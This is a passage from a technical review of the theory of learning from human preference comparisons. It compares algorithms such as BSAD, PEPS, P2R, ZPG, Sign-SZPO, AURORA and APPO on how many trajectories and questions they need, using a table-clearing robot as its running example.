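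For a task with a finite list of situations and actions, Wang and colleagues' method needs on the order of H³SA/ε² trajectories, which is what the reinforcement-learning algorithm inside it would need with true rewards. The number of questions is of the order of

H² · S² · A² / (α² · ε²),

where α is the smallest slope of the link function over the possible differences in reward. S · A is the number of unknown rewards, one for each action in each situation. The formula contains its square because the interface may have to ask about every one of them and has to measure each more precisely when there are many.

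The slope can matter more than anything else in this formula. In this version, people compare single decisions whose rewards differ by at most 1, and the logistic curve has a slope of at least 0.197 over that range. If they compared whole runs whose rewards could differ by 5, the smallest slope would be 0.0066 and 1/α² would be about 870 times as large. When people are almost certain to prefer one run, their answers give little information about how much higher its reward is.

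Zhang and colleagues object to reward inference for other reasons. A fitted reward model can overfit the answers, and it can be wrong about behaviour unlike anything people judged, which training may lead the policy to adopt. BSAD has no reward model to fail in these ways. But it can't use an answer about two grips in one situation to learn about any other situation, while P2R can use one answer to rule out reward functions across all situations.

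### What the simulations can test

Zhang and colleagues also used their simulations of the jackpot problem to compare BSAD with other algorithms. The learner starts in one of two identical situations, chooses between the risky and the steady action, and receives the outcome. Throughout training, BSAD had a better policy than a batched version of PEPS, for every fixed exploration length they tried. It also did about as well as Q-learning, a standard algorithm that sees the true rewards, and better than P2R and REGIME, which are both based on reward inference. BSAD took 0.17 seconds of computing time, PEPS 0.18, Q-learning 1.1, REGIME 4.6 and P2R 5.9.

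The simulations involve only one choice between two actions, so they can't test the theorem's claims about how the amount of data needed grows with S, A or H. They also use Zhang and colleagues' own adaptation of PEPS. The comparison with P2R and REGIME is hard to interpret because the paper uses only an exact evaluator. If those two methods learned from the same evaluator, its answers may not identify the best policy, according to Wang and colleagues' proof.

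Xu and colleagues tested PEPS on two slightly larger problems, a grid of 16 squares and a random task with 20 situations, using two to eight runs per situation. PEPS beat both earlier methods they tried. On the grid, with a nearly exact evaluator, PEPS almost always found the best policy.

### Almost no harder than learning from rewards?

Zhang and colleagues conclude that RLHF is "almost no harder than classic RL", except for a polynomial factor in the number of actions and the length of a run. They compare BSAD with MOCA, an algorithm that learns from numerical rewards and is analysed in *Beyond No Regret* (Wagenmaker, Simchowitz and Jamieson, 2021). The table below gives leading terms without constants and logarithms. The MOCA entry is the one Zhang and colleagues give, and the PEPS entry is for the version that uses fewer comparisons.

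| Algorithm | What it learns from | Result | Trajectories | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSAD | Comparisons of batches | Best policy | S·A³·H³·M/(g²p²) | S·A³·H³/(g²p²) |
| PEPS | Comparisons of single trajectories | Within ε | S²·A·H²/ε³ | S·A·H²/ε² |
| P2R | Repeated comparisons of single decisions, known link function | Within ε | S·A·H³/ε² | S²·A²·H²/(α²ε²) |
| MOCA | Numerical rewards | Best policy | S·A·H³/(Δ_min²p) | None |

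The rows use slightly different units. Xu and colleagues scale rewards so that a whole run earns at most 1, and their S is the total number of situations across all decisions, which would be 100 for the robot. Wang and colleagues allow a reward of up to 1 for each decision.

At Lemma 1's batch size, BSAD's bound is larger than MOCA's by a factor of A² · D²/p. If the robot is equally likely to be in each of its 20 situations, p is 1/20 and the factor is 9 × 25 × 20 = 4,500. Both bounds are upper bounds, so the true difference may be much smaller, and part of it comes from the algorithm rather than the use of comparisons, as the knockout tournament shows. Still, a factor this large gives little support to the claim "almost no harder".

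The claim also refers only to trajectories. Once the robot has a numerical reward, Q-learning and MOCA don't need a person to watch it, whereas BSAD needs a person to look at part of every run. P2R supports the claim better because it needs no more trajectories than learning from rewards, and the number of questions it requires doesn't grow with the number of runs the learning algorithm makes.

Zhang and colleagues present BSAD's linear growth in S as an improvement on PEPS, whose bound on robot steps contains S². (Their table lists PEPS in steps and BSAD in trajectories of H steps each.) The improvement holds only if p stays the same as S grows. If chance decides where the robot ends up, p is at most 1/S in some situation, so S/p² is at least S³.

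BSAD guarantees the best action in every situation, so its bound includes the full number of comparisons even for situations that hardly matter. A situation that the robot can reach in at most one run in a thousand raises the bound by a factor of up to a million, even though the worst possible mistake there would lose an average of only 0.005 cups per run. PEPS guarantees only a policy within ε of the best, so it can accept larger errors in situations that are hard to reach.

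Near-ties cause the same difficulty, because the smallest gap in any of the 100 situations determines the batch size for all of them. An exact tie in one situation at the last decision can keep BSAD there forever. Makers who accept a small loss can follow Xu and colleagues and divide the permitted loss ε by H, since the losses from successive decisions add up. If they permit a loss of half a cup per run, the tolerance is 0.1 cups per decision, and the rule of 5D divided by the tolerance gives a batch size of 250.

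## When evaluators are noisy: panels, link functions and the limits of batching

Lemma 1, the batch-size tables and the simulations of BSAD all assume an exact evaluator. *Sign-SZPO* (Zhang and Ying, 2025) allows for mistakes by applying the link function u to batches. The probability that a person prefers one batch to another is u(x), where x is the first batch's average reward minus the second's. If u is the logistic function, this is the Bradley–Terry model applied to batches.

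### A ceiling on the winning chance

In the jackpot example with D = 10 and ε = 0.5, the risky action leads by 9 in one out of ten single comparisons and trails by 0.5 in the other nine. A Bradley–Terry evaluator picks it 99.99% of the time after a jackpot and 37.8% of the time otherwise, or 44% overall. As the batch grows, the difference between the averages approaches the value gap of 0.45, where the logistic curve gives the risky action a 61.1% chance of being picked. No batch size gives a higher chance, because the curve never rises above its tangent at 0.45 for any difference that can occur.

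| Batch size M | Risky action wins, exact evaluator | Risky action wins, Bradley–Terry person | Questions for δ = 0.05 | Trajectories read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 44.0% | No number is enough | – |
| 2 | 19% | 49.3% | No number is enough | – |
| 3 | 27% | 53.0% | 1,625 | 9,750 |
| 6 | 47% | 57.3% | 282 | 3,384 |
| 18 | 85% | 59.8% | 155 | 5,580 |
| 100 | 94% | 60.8% | 128 | 25,600 |
| 3,951 | Almost always | 61.1% | 123 | 972,000 |

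The last two columns are for the Bradley–Terry person. Large batches remove the chance variation in the trajectories but not the chance variation in the person's choices. However much the person reads, the makers still need 123 answers, while an exact evaluator would settle the question in six. For small gaps the winning chance levels off at about 1/2 + Δ/4, so the number of questions can't fall below the count given earlier for steady rewards, about

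8 ln(1/δ) / Δ².

Noise also helps when batches are small, because a noisy person favours larger leads more often than smaller ones. The risky action wins a majority with batches of three for the Bradley–Terry person, compared with seven for the exact evaluator. The batch size that requires the least reading is six, at which an exact evaluator would still favour the wrong action. A person five times less sensitive to reward would pick the risky action even in single comparisons, 51.3% of the time. But that share levels off at 52.2% as batches grow, and the minimum number of questions rises from 123 to about 3,000.

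### How large a batch is still useful

When the average reward difference follows a bell curve and the gap is small, we can combine the two sources of noise in one formula. A standard approximation to the average of a logistic curve over a bell curve gives

n ≈ (8 + πσ²/M) × ln(1/δ) / Δ²,

with rewards in units in which a lead of one wins 73% of the time. The 8 comes from the person's noise, and πσ²/M is the term that an exact evaluator would leave. The approximation is accurate to within about 10%, as long as Δ is small enough for the logistic curve to be nearly straight.

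Multiplying by 2M gives the reading:

2M × n ≈ (16M + 2πσ²) × ln(1/δ) / Δ².

For an exact evaluator, the first term is missing, and batch size hardly affects the number of trajectories read until M reaches σ²/Δ². For the Bradley–Terry person, that number doubles by about M = 0.4σ², whatever the gap. Suppose the gap is 0.45 in the bell-curve problem where σ is 20 times the gap. At M = 1, the person's noise adds only a few per cent to the number of trajectories read. At M = 100, the noise nearly quadruples it, from 8,200 to about 32,000.

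If each question costs a fixed charge F and each trajectory c to read, the cheapest batch size is now

M ≈ σ × √(πF/(16c)).

With F = 20c, this gives a best batch size of about 18 trajectories a side, compared with about 110 for an exact evaluator. The best size no longer depends on the gap Δ, so makers who know σ and the person's sensitivity can choose M without knowing Δ. The batch must still be large enough that rare jackpots or accidents don't mislead the person.

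All this depends on where the person's errors arise. In Zhang and Ying's explanation of the Bradley–Terry model, each person adds a random private value to the true reward of each option. If a person adds one such value to a whole batch, the floor applies. If the person instead misjudges each trajectory separately and then averages the judgements accurately, the errors average out too. In the jackpot example, these errors would raise the effective σ² from 8.1 to 11.4 and the amount of reading by about 40%, with no floor. The experiments with ZPG and Sign-SZPO use simulated evaluators, so they can't show which description fits people better. *Sign-SZPO* recommends small batches for a different reason, which is that people may not be able to average a large batch accurately.

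### What a panel adds

The makers could also show the same pair to several people and adopt the majority verdict. As the panel grows, it behaves more like an exact evaluator and shares more of its faults. In the jackpot example with single trajectories, one Bradley–Terry evaluator picks the risky action 44% of the time, a majority of five picks it 35% of the time, and a majority of a very large panel picks it only 10% of the time.

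The *share* of the panel that prefers one side is more informative. As P2R does with repeated comparisons, the makers can convert any share p into a lead by inverting the logistic curve:

lead = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A computer can then average the leads over many pairs, and nobody has to judge a batch.

A small panel makes this estimate unreliable, and comparing more pairs doesn't fix this. When all five members of a panel agree, p is 0 or 1 and the formula gives an infinite lead, so the makers have to cap it. With rewards between 0 and 10, the natural cap is 10. In the jackpot example, a jackpot then counts as 10 instead of 9, which is a small error. But a panel of five unanimously rejects an ordinary run of the risky action 9% of the time, and each rejection counts as −10 although the true difference is −0.5. Averaged over many panels, an ordinary run appears to trail by 1.22. The estimated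 value gap is then 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1.22, or about −0.10, so the steady action looks better. With a panel of 100, the estimate is +0.54, close to the true gap of 0.45, and the risky action correctly looks better.

### Improving a policy step by step

Zhang and Ying build an entire learning algorithm on this conversion, the *zeroth-order policy gradient* (ZPG). It applies to policies with d adjustable numbers, or parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, so it doesn't need a finite list of situations. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the parameters raises the expected reward fastest. "Zeroth-order" means that the algorithm estimates this direction by comparing values, without calculating any derivatives. Each update has five steps:

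1. The computer draws a random direction and moves the parameters a distance μ along it, which gives a slightly different policy.
2. The robot makes N runs with the current policy and N with the changed one, and the computer pairs them up.
3. J people compare the two trajectories in every pair.
4. The computer converts each panel's share into a lead and averages the N leads, which estimates the difference in value between the policies.
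5. It multiplies this difference by d/μ and moves the parameters along the random direction by an amount proportional to the result. If the changed policy was worse, the parameters move the opposite way.

After T updates, Zhang and Ying's bound on the average squared length of the gradient is of the order of

Hd/T + d²√(log J)/√J + Hd√d/√N,

where H is the number of decisions in a run. A gradient of length zero means that no small change would bring a first-order improvement. The policy may still be far worse than the best one, because the algorithm can settle on a local peak. BSAD and PEPS guarantee more, but only for a finite list of situations.

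The term Hd/T comes from searching in random directions. A random direction in d dimensions is mostly unrelated to the gradient, so more parameters require more updates. The term with J comes from the panels' limited size. Because the inverse link function is curved, applying it to a noisy share gives a biased lead. Increasing N makes the average more precise but doesn't remove this bias. The term with N covers the chance variation in the robot's runs, which averages out with more pairs.

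Both terms depend on μ. Step 5 multiplies every error in the estimated difference by d/μ, so a tiny change of policy greatly amplifies the panels' errors. A large change measures the slope over too long a distance, which adds an error of order μ²d² to the squared gradient. Zhang and Ying set μ² to the larger of 1/√J and H/√(dN). Substituting these two values into μ²d² gives d²/√J and Hd√d/√N, which are the last two terms of the bound apart from the logarithm.

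To bring the squared gradient down to ε, each term has to be of order ε. Ignoring logarithms, this requires

- T of order Hd/ε updates,
- J of order d⁴/ε² people per pair, and
- N of order H²d³/ε² pairs per update.

The total number of answers is the product of the three, H³d⁸/ε⁵. The number of trajectories is of order H³d⁴/ε³, so the panels account for a factor of d⁴/ε² in the number of answers. Halving ε multiplies the answers by 32, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies them by 256.

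#### The grid experiments

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG on a grid of 25 squares with four possible moves from each, which makes 100 parameters. Each run lasted 20 moves, and each move went the opposite way with probability 0.4. At ε = 1, the formula gives 8 × 10¹⁹ answers before constants and logarithms. The experiment used 1,000 updates, 1,000 pairs per update and 1,000 simulated people per pair, or a billion answers in total. At four seconds per answer, about the pace of Christiano and colleagues' contractors, real people would need 1.1 million hours, or about 550 working years. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that the number of queries may limit the method's practicality and suggest using AI feedback or reusing old answers.

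ZPG reached an average return of 1.94 with Bradley–Terry evaluators. A fitted reward model with a standard learning algorithm reached 1.80 with the same number of trajectories and answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to the comparisons through a formula that is valid only when actions have predictable results, reached −4.13. A version of DPO that kept updating its reference policy reached 1.71. Each figure has a margin of error of 0.09, so ZPG's lead over the reward model is small.

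The theory requires panels of order H², which is 400 for this grid if we take the unspecified constant to be one. Zhang and Ying also tried panels of 100, with evaluators whose choices depended slightly on which trajectory came first. (One figure caption gives the smaller panel size as 200.) ZPG's final return was 2.02 with the smaller panel and 2.13 with 1,000 people. A related algorithm that changes only some of the parameters at a time did better with the smaller panel, reaching 2.16 compared with 1.90 for the larger one. Training fluctuated more with fewer people, but these results give no sign that 100 is too few.

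Another test fits the bound better. The computer divided the parameters into blocks and improved them in parallel, with the same 1,000 people split among the blocks. Using more blocks made learning faster, but it also meant a smaller panel for each block, which led to worse final policies.

### When nearly everyone agrees

Panels are poor at measuring large leads. After a jackpot, the risky action leads by 9, and under the Bradley–Terry model only about one person in 8,100 prefers the steady action. A panel of 1,000 would usually be unanimous, as it would be for a lead of 12 or 20.

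We can work out the panel size that a given lead requires. The standard error of the share is √(u(1 − u)/J). The slope of the logistic curve at lead x is also u(1 − u), and a flat curve turns a small error in the share into a large error in the lead. Dividing one by the other gives the lead a standard error of 1/√(J × u(1 − u)). Because 1/(u(1 − u)) equals 2 + e^x + e^(−x), a standard error of s requires about

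J = (2 + e^x + e^(−x)) / s²

people.

| True lead | Share preferring the better side | People needed for a standard error of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16 |
| 1 | 73% | 21 |
| 3 | 95% | 89 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 602 |
| 9 | 99.99% | 32,400 |

Once the lead is large, each extra unit multiplies the required panel size by about e, or 2.7. This problem, known as saturation, affects only methods that require an estimate of the lead's size. If the goal is only to find out which side is better, a large lead is ideal, and half a dozen answers are enough.

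Saturation also appears in the theory of reward inference. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) presents REGIME, an algorithm that collects all its human feedback in a single session. The robot first explores without feedback. The computer then selects pairs of policies that differ in ways the earlier pairs did not cover, and the robot runs each policy once. People compare all the resulting trajectories, and the computer fits a reward function to their answers and looks for the best policy under it.

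REGIME assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features of the situation and the action. It needs on the order of κ²d²/ε² answers, ignoring the length of a run and the size of the features. The number of situations affects this count only if it affects d. An earlier algorithm by Pacchiano and colleagues needed extra answers that grew with the square of the number of situations, because it asked for feedback throughout exploration.

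The factor κ is 1/α, where α is the smallest slope of the link function, as in Wang and colleagues' bound. For rewards up to r_max it is

κ = 2 + e^(r_max) + e^(−r_max).

Zhan and colleagues print 2r_max in the exponents, but their definition of κ gives r_max, which they also use in their later discussion. For the table-clearing robot, with rewards of up to five cups, κ is about 150 and κ² about 22,600. With rewards of up to 10, κ² is 485 million. The number of answers needed to measure a single lead is proportional to κ, so the square may be an artifact of the proof.

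#### Comparing single actions

Zhan and colleagues address this by asking about one decision instead of a whole run. The person sees a situation and two actions, and judges which is better if the robot acts perfectly afterwards. The answers then depend only on how much expected reward one wrong action can lose. If a bad grip loses at most one cup and the robot can carry on normally, the largest lead is 1 instead of 5, and κ² shrinks by the same factor of about 870 as in P2R's bound.

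The saving disappears if one mistake can ruin the whole run, for example by tipping over the table. The method also requires the person to imagine perfect play after an action, which may be hard in an unfamiliar task. With BSAD, the person can watch the rest of the run instead.

### The exponential factor inside ZPG

The bound for ZPG grows with the cube of H, but it omits the greatest steepness of the inverse link function, L, which Zhang and Ying treat as a constant. Under the Bradley–Terry model with rewards from 0 to H, L is 2 + e^H + e^(−H), the same expression as κ, which is about 485 million for runs of 20 decisions.

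In the experiments, Zhang and Ying trimmed every share to lie between 0.001 and 0.999, which lowers L to about 1,000 but also limits the largest lead the computer can estimate to ln 999, or about 6.9. In the jackpot example, this limit would cut the estimated gap from 0.45 to 0.24, even with an unlimited panel. The risky action would still have the higher estimated value, but if the true gap were smaller, the estimate could have the wrong sign.

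Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Networked Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the role of L openly. They extend ZPG to groups of robots that communicate only with their neighbours. Each robot has its own panel, which watches recordings of that robot and those near it. The theorem's condition on the panel size contains an alarming exponential:

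J ≥ e^(8G²/L²),

where G is the largest total reward that one robot can collect during a run, with later rewards counting for less.

This condition is harmless. The inverse link function has to cover reward differences from −2G to 2G while the share moves between 0 and 1, so its slope must be at least 4G somewhere, which means L ≥ 4G. The exponent is then at most one half, so the right-hand side is at most 1.65. The theorem's other conditions on J require no more than three people.

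The exponential growth in the required panel size comes mainly from the error bound. Dai and colleagues prove that the average error in the estimated lead from a panel of J people is at most about L√(2 ln J / J). If leads can reach 5 and people follow the Bradley–Terry model, L is 150, and lowering the bound to 0.5 requires a panel of about 2.7 million people. The direct calculation gave 602 people for a standard error of 0.5 at a lead of 5, so most of the 2.7 million comes from the way the bound is proved.

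Dai and colleagues simulated panels of 200 to 1,000 people. In one task, four robots each submitted 500 pairs to a panel of 1,000, for a total of two million answers per update. Raising the panel size from 200 to 1,000 brought modest gains, while raising the number of pairs from 100 to 500 helped more, so for this task at least, it was better to use extra answers on new pairs than on larger panels. Dai and colleagues note that the answers could come from a trained preference model instead of people.

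### Learning without the link function

Converting shares into leads also requires the makers to know the link function, and a wrong curve gives wrong leads. *Sign-SZPO*, a later paper by Zhang and Ying, describes an algorithm that needs only the direction of the difference. As in ZPG, the computer draws a random direction and changes the policy slightly. The person then compares N pairs of batches, one batch from each policy. If the changed policy wins the majority, the algorithm moves the parameters along the random direction. Otherwise, it moves them the opposite way. The step size does not depend on how large the majority is. On average these steps increase the expected reward, because a small change increases it when the change points partly along the gradient.

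The link function can be any smooth, increasing function with a positive slope at zero, as long as it treats the two sides of a comparison alike. Wang and colleagues proved that an unknown link function can make the best policy impossible to identify. Sign-SZPO's guarantee is consistent with this result because it includes an error from finite batches. Batches of size M may favour the worse of two policies when their values are close, and Zhang and Ying prove that the value differences at which this is a risk are at most of order H/√M, up to logarithmic factors.

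Their bound on the average length of the gradient is of the order of

√d × (√(H/T) + 1/(√u′(0) × N^(1/4)) + √(H/√M)),

up to logarithms, where u′(0) is the slope of the link function at zero and the last term uses the H/√M limit. Setting each term to √ε gives figures that we can compare with those for ZPG. The comparison is rough, because ZPG's theorem limits the average of the *squared* length, which is a slightly stronger guarantee.

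| Leading terms | ZPG | Sign-SZPO |
|---|---|---|
| People per pair | d⁴/ε² | 1 |
| Batch size M | 1 | H²d²/ε² |
| Answers | H³d⁸/ε⁵ | H·d³/ε³ |
| Trajectories generated | H³d⁴/ε³ | H³d⁵/ε⁵ |
| Trajectories read | H³d⁸/ε⁵ | H³d⁵/ε⁵ |

Sign-SZPO needs far fewer answers, and its bound depends on the link function's slope only at zero, where saturation is not a problem. The number of answers is proportional to 1/u′(0)², which is 16 for the Bradley–Terry model. But the batches are too large for anyone to read even one question. On the grid with 100 parameters and 20 moves, the formula gives M = 4 million trajectories a side at ε = 1.

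In their experiments, Zhang and Ying went to the other extreme and used one pair of single trajectories per update. They trained two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, starting from policies that imitated an expert. The simulated evaluator followed either the logistic curve or a straight line, but the algorithms they compared against always assumed the logistic curve.

| Average final return | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
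|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the linear evaluator, ZPG's return fell by 388 on one robot and 248 on the other, while Sign-SZPO's fell by less than 50 on both. Zhang and Ying attribute ZPG's losses to the wrong link function. That explanation is doubtful if each pair received only one answer, because the share is then always 0 or 1. ZPG trims that share and converts it into one of two leads, equal in size and opposite in sign. It therefore learns only the direction of the lead, as Sign-SZPO does, and the two methods' steps differ mainly in length.

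Zhang and Ying point out that the robots' movements are mostly predictable, so repeated runs of one policy vary little. The good results with single trajectories therefore don't show that small batches are generally safe.

### Removing the factor by choosing better pairs

REGIME selects its pairs before it has any answers, so it can't avoid lopsided ones. An online learner, which collects comparisons while the policy changes, can compare each new candidate with the best one so far. If the candidate is much worse or much better, a few answers show it, and the size of the difference doesn't matter. If the two are close, the logistic curve is at its steepest and each answer is most informative. This reasoning applies most directly to language models, where a given response to a given prompt has a fixed reward. When outcomes depend on chance, as in the jackpot example, the size of the difference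 still matters.

*Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) studies this problem for language models under the Bradley–Terry model. In each round, the language model generates new answers for people to compare. As the title indicates, the paper aims to use preferences to guide exploration and so avoid exponential growth with the largest reward.

Other exponential factors remain. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) proves that a learner's regret over T rounds of Bradley–Terry comparisons is at most of the order of

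η × e^(2η) × log T × log(K·T/δ),

where K is the number of reward functions under consideration. The parameter η usually sets how loosely training ties the policy to its starting point. The bound improves on earlier work by removing a measure of how complex the set of reward functions is, but the dependence on η is unchanged. Raising η from 1 to 2 multiplies the bound by about 15.

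## Asking only when the answer is uncertain

With 20 situations at each of five decisions, and three grips in each situation, the table-clearing robot has 300 unknown rewards. BSAD handles every situation separately, but many of those rewards probably depend on the same few features, such as how fast the hand moves and how close it passes to the other cups. If the makers can measure d such features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, the robot only has to learn d weights from people's answers.

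Suppose that in one situation two grips differ only in speed. An answer about them is evidence about the weight of speed, which matters wherever the robot can choose between a faster and a slower grip. P2R and REGIME use answers from one situation in others in this way. If the situations have nothing in common, every action in every situation needs its own feature, and d is the number of situations times the number of actions.

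Once answers carry over from one pair to another, a computer can often predict what a person would say about a new pair and doesn't need to ask. Two algorithms, AURORA and APPO, use different tests to decide when to skip a question.

### AURORA: ask if the best action is in doubt

AURORA is the algorithm for which Sekhari and colleagues prove their combined worst-case and gap bounds. In each round the robot meets a situation, and AURORA takes four steps:

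1. A regression program fits a preference function to the answers so far. For any two actions in any situation, the function gives a score between −1 and 1 for how strongly people prefer the first.
2. AURORA keeps every function that stays close to the fitted predictions on the pairs people have already judged. It adds up the squared differences over all past questions and discards a function once the sum exceeds a limit β.
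3. It lists the action that each remaining function ranks first.
4. If the list contains only one action, the robot takes it and the person gets no question. Otherwise, AURORA draws two actions from the list and asks the person to compare them.

Suppose one remaining function gives speed little weight and another gives it a lot. On a nearly empty table, both rank the quick grip first, so AURORA doesn't ask the person. Beside a wine glass, they rank different grips first, so AURORA asks, because the weight on speed now changes the choice of grip.

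Its query bound is the smaller of T and d²/Δ², where d is the *eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest list of cases in which no case can be reliably predicted from the earlier ones, because two functions can agree closely on all of those and still differ on the new one. For weighted sums, d is the number of features, up to a logarithmic factor.

Every question involves a disagreement of at least Δ between two functions. If an inferior action is on the list, some remaining function rates it at least as high as the best action. The true function, which stays in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, rates the best action higher by at least Δ. The two functions therefore differ by at least Δ on that pair, and the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. Only this argument uses the gap, so AURORA doesn't need it as an input.

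#### Where the square of d comes from

In full, the gap term of the query bound is A³β³d²/Δ², where A is the number of actions. The exponents come from a switch in how AURORA draws its pairs. It first draws uniformly from the list. Once the disagreements over all past questions add up to √(AT/β), it favours actions that the fitted function rates highly, to limit the regret.

While the draws are uniform, the most disputed pair comes up with probability at least 1/A², so the number of questions is on the order of A²βd/Δ², and their disagreements add up to about A²βd/Δ. If that total stays below √(AT/β), the switch never happens, and the number of questions grows only in proportion to d. If the total can reach √(AT/β), then T is at most about A³β³d²/Δ², so even asking in every round stays within the bound. The bound needs d² only for these shorter runs. Sekhari and colleagues conjecture that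 the dependence on d can be improved.

The limit β is a more serious obstacle in practice. For a linear link function, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 rounds, the paper's constants make β at least 2,300. Scores lie between −1 and 1, so each question adds at most 4 to a function's sum, and no function can drop out during the first 575 questions. With three actions, d = 10 and Δ = 0.25, the gap bound at this β guarantees fewer questions than rounds only after about 500 trillion rounds. Saving questions with AURORA would require a much smaller β, for which the proof no longer holds.

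Sekhari and colleagues also prove a lower bound. For any algorithm whose regret is at most on the order of √(AT) on every problem, there is a problem with a gap Δ of √(A/T) on which the algorithm must ask on the order of A/Δ² questions. With four actions and 10,000 rounds, the gap is 0.02 and A/Δ² is 10,000, so the algorithm has to ask in a fixed share of all rounds. Like the upper bound, the lower bound grows with the inverse square of the gap, but it has A where the upper bound has A³d², so it doesn't show that the d² factor is unavoidable.

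Near-ties can also remove the saving. Without a minimum gap that holds in all situations, the bound on the number of comparisons gains a term that grows with the square of the number of near-tied rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, 100 near-ties are enough to raise this term to 10,000, the number of comparisons needed to ask every time.

#### Whole runs

For runs of H decisions, Sekhari and colleagues use one copy of AURORA per decision, which multiplies the bounds by H. The person compares two actions by what would happen if an expert took over afterwards. The robot can outperform this expert. Suppose the expert usually picks the quick grip but judges that a careful grip now, followed by her usual way of working, would save more cups. The robot then learns to use the careful grip.

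In the jackpot example with single trajectories, AURORA would learn to rank the steady action first and then stop asking.

### APPO: ask if the pair is unfamiliar

Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, instead decide whether to ask based on the uncertainty about a particular pair. Their algorithm, Active Proximal Policy Optimization (APPO), assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features. In each round it draws one action at random as a baseline. It then picks the action with the highest plausible reward, which is the estimated reward plus an allowance for uncertainty. It asks a person to compare the two actions only if the uncertainty about the pair exceeds a threshold Γ.

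The uncertainty depends on which pairs people have already judged. Suppose grips have two features, speed and clearance. People have answered 100 questions about grips that differ only by one unit of speed and 25 about grips that differ only by one unit of clearance. Leaving out a small constant, the uncertainty is 1/√100 = 0.1 for a unit of speed and 1/√25 = 0.2 for a unit of clearance. For a pair that differs by one unit of each, it is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22. At Γ = 0.25, APPO would skip the question about this pair, even though nobody has judged a pair that differs in both features.

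The query bound follows from the same arithmetic, if we ignore constants and logarithms:

1. Bringing the uncertainty about one feature down to Γ takes 1/Γ² questions, so d features take about d/Γ².
2. The error in a predicted reward difference can be about √d times the uncertainty, because all d weights may be slightly wrong at once.
3. APPO picks the action with the highest plausible reward. If it skips the question, that action can be worse than the best one by at most 2√d × Γ.
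4. Setting Γ just below Δ/(2√d) keeps this loss below Δ. Every inferior action loses at least Δ, so the action must be the best one.
5. With this threshold, the d/Γ² questions become 4d²/Δ².

For d = 10 and Δ = 0.25, that is 6,400 questions. This total doesn't grow with the number of actions, which matters for language models, where every possible answer to a prompt is an action. It is, however, proportional to the inverse square of the link function's smallest slope, which Ji and colleagues treat as a constant. For a logistic link function and reward differences of up to 2, this multiplies the 6,400 by about 90.

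Step 4 of APPO requires a value for Δ. If the makers' figure is half the true gap, APPO sends people four times as many questions as necessary. If the figure is too high, APPO may stop sending questions while it is still choosing the wrong action, and it learns nothing from the rounds it skips. Ji and colleagues suggest trying several values of Δ, but each trial would need its own answers, and the makers would need some other way to tell which trial had found the best actions.

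Ji and colleagues also present the bound as an improvement on AURORA's by a factor of A³, but the two papers measure regret differently. AURORA's regret includes the losses from both actions in a pair, while APPO's leaves out the randomly drawn baseline. Ji and colleagues justify this by pointing out that a chatbot's users choose the better of the answers they see. If the baseline counted, APPO's regret would grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

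The two papers also define the gap Δ differently. In Sekhari and colleagues' paper, it is a preference margin, the smallest score by which people prefer the best action to any other. With a linear link function, this margin is twice the probability gap g. The Bradley–Terry person picks the careful grip over the quick one 67% of the time, so the margin is 0.34 and 1/Δ² is about 9. In Ji and colleagues' paper, Δ is a difference in reward, which is one cup for these two grips, so 1/Δ² is 1. The two definitions agree if the preference score is the difference in reward.

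### Half the questions for a chatbot

Ji and colleagues also tested a practical version for language models, Active Direct Preference Optimization (ADPO). A large neural network isn't a weighted sum of known features, so ADPO needs another measure of uncertainty. It uses the lead that the model itself predicts for one answer over the other. If the lead is below 1.5, which means that the model gives its favourite less than an 82% chance of winning, ADPO asks for the preference. Otherwise, it trains on the model's own guess, called a pseudo-label. (The formula in the paper has the two cases the wrong way round, but the text and the results make the intended rule clear.)

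ADPO measures uncertainty by the size of the predicted lead, which differs from APPO's measure. A predicted lead can be small because the two answers are equally good, in which case another preference adds little. It can also be large and wrong on an unfamiliar subject, where APPO would request a preference and ADPO wouldn't. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't carry over to ADPO.

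The experiment used Zephyr-7B, a chat model with seven billion parameters, and a dataset of about 62,000 prompts, each with two answers and a stored preference between them. Each question therefore meant looking up the stored preference instead of asking a person. The scores are averages over six standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Training method | Labels used | Average score |
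|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 0 | 57.29 |
| Ordinary DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.60 |
| Ordinary DPO, all data | 62,000 | 58.66 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.01 |
| ADPO without pseudo-labels | 38,000 to 43,000 | 58.44 to 58.50 |

ADPO beat ordinary DPO by 0.35 points with about half the labels. But ordinary DPO lost only 0.06 points when it stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the second half of the data was unnecessary. Without pseudo-labels, which are the model's own confident guesses, ADPO used more labels than the shortened DPO run and scored slightly lower. ADPO's advantage therefore seems to come from training on those guesses, not from choosing better comparisons to label.

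ADPO's advantage over DPO also depends on a single test, TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods. ADPO scored 3.6 points higher on that test, but DPO scored an average of 0.3 points higher on the other five. Lowering the threshold to 1.0 cut the number of labels to 16,000 and raised the TruthfulQA score further, but the mathematics score dropped to 20.4, compared with 29.7 for ordinary DPO.

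### Active choice against random choice

The obvious baseline for any method of choosing questions is random choice. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for online DPO, where the model writes new answers throughout training. Its active method picks the prompts on which the model's answers vary most, then the pairs with the largest predicted lead. ADPO requests a comparison when the predicted lead is small, so the experiment does not replicate ADPO.

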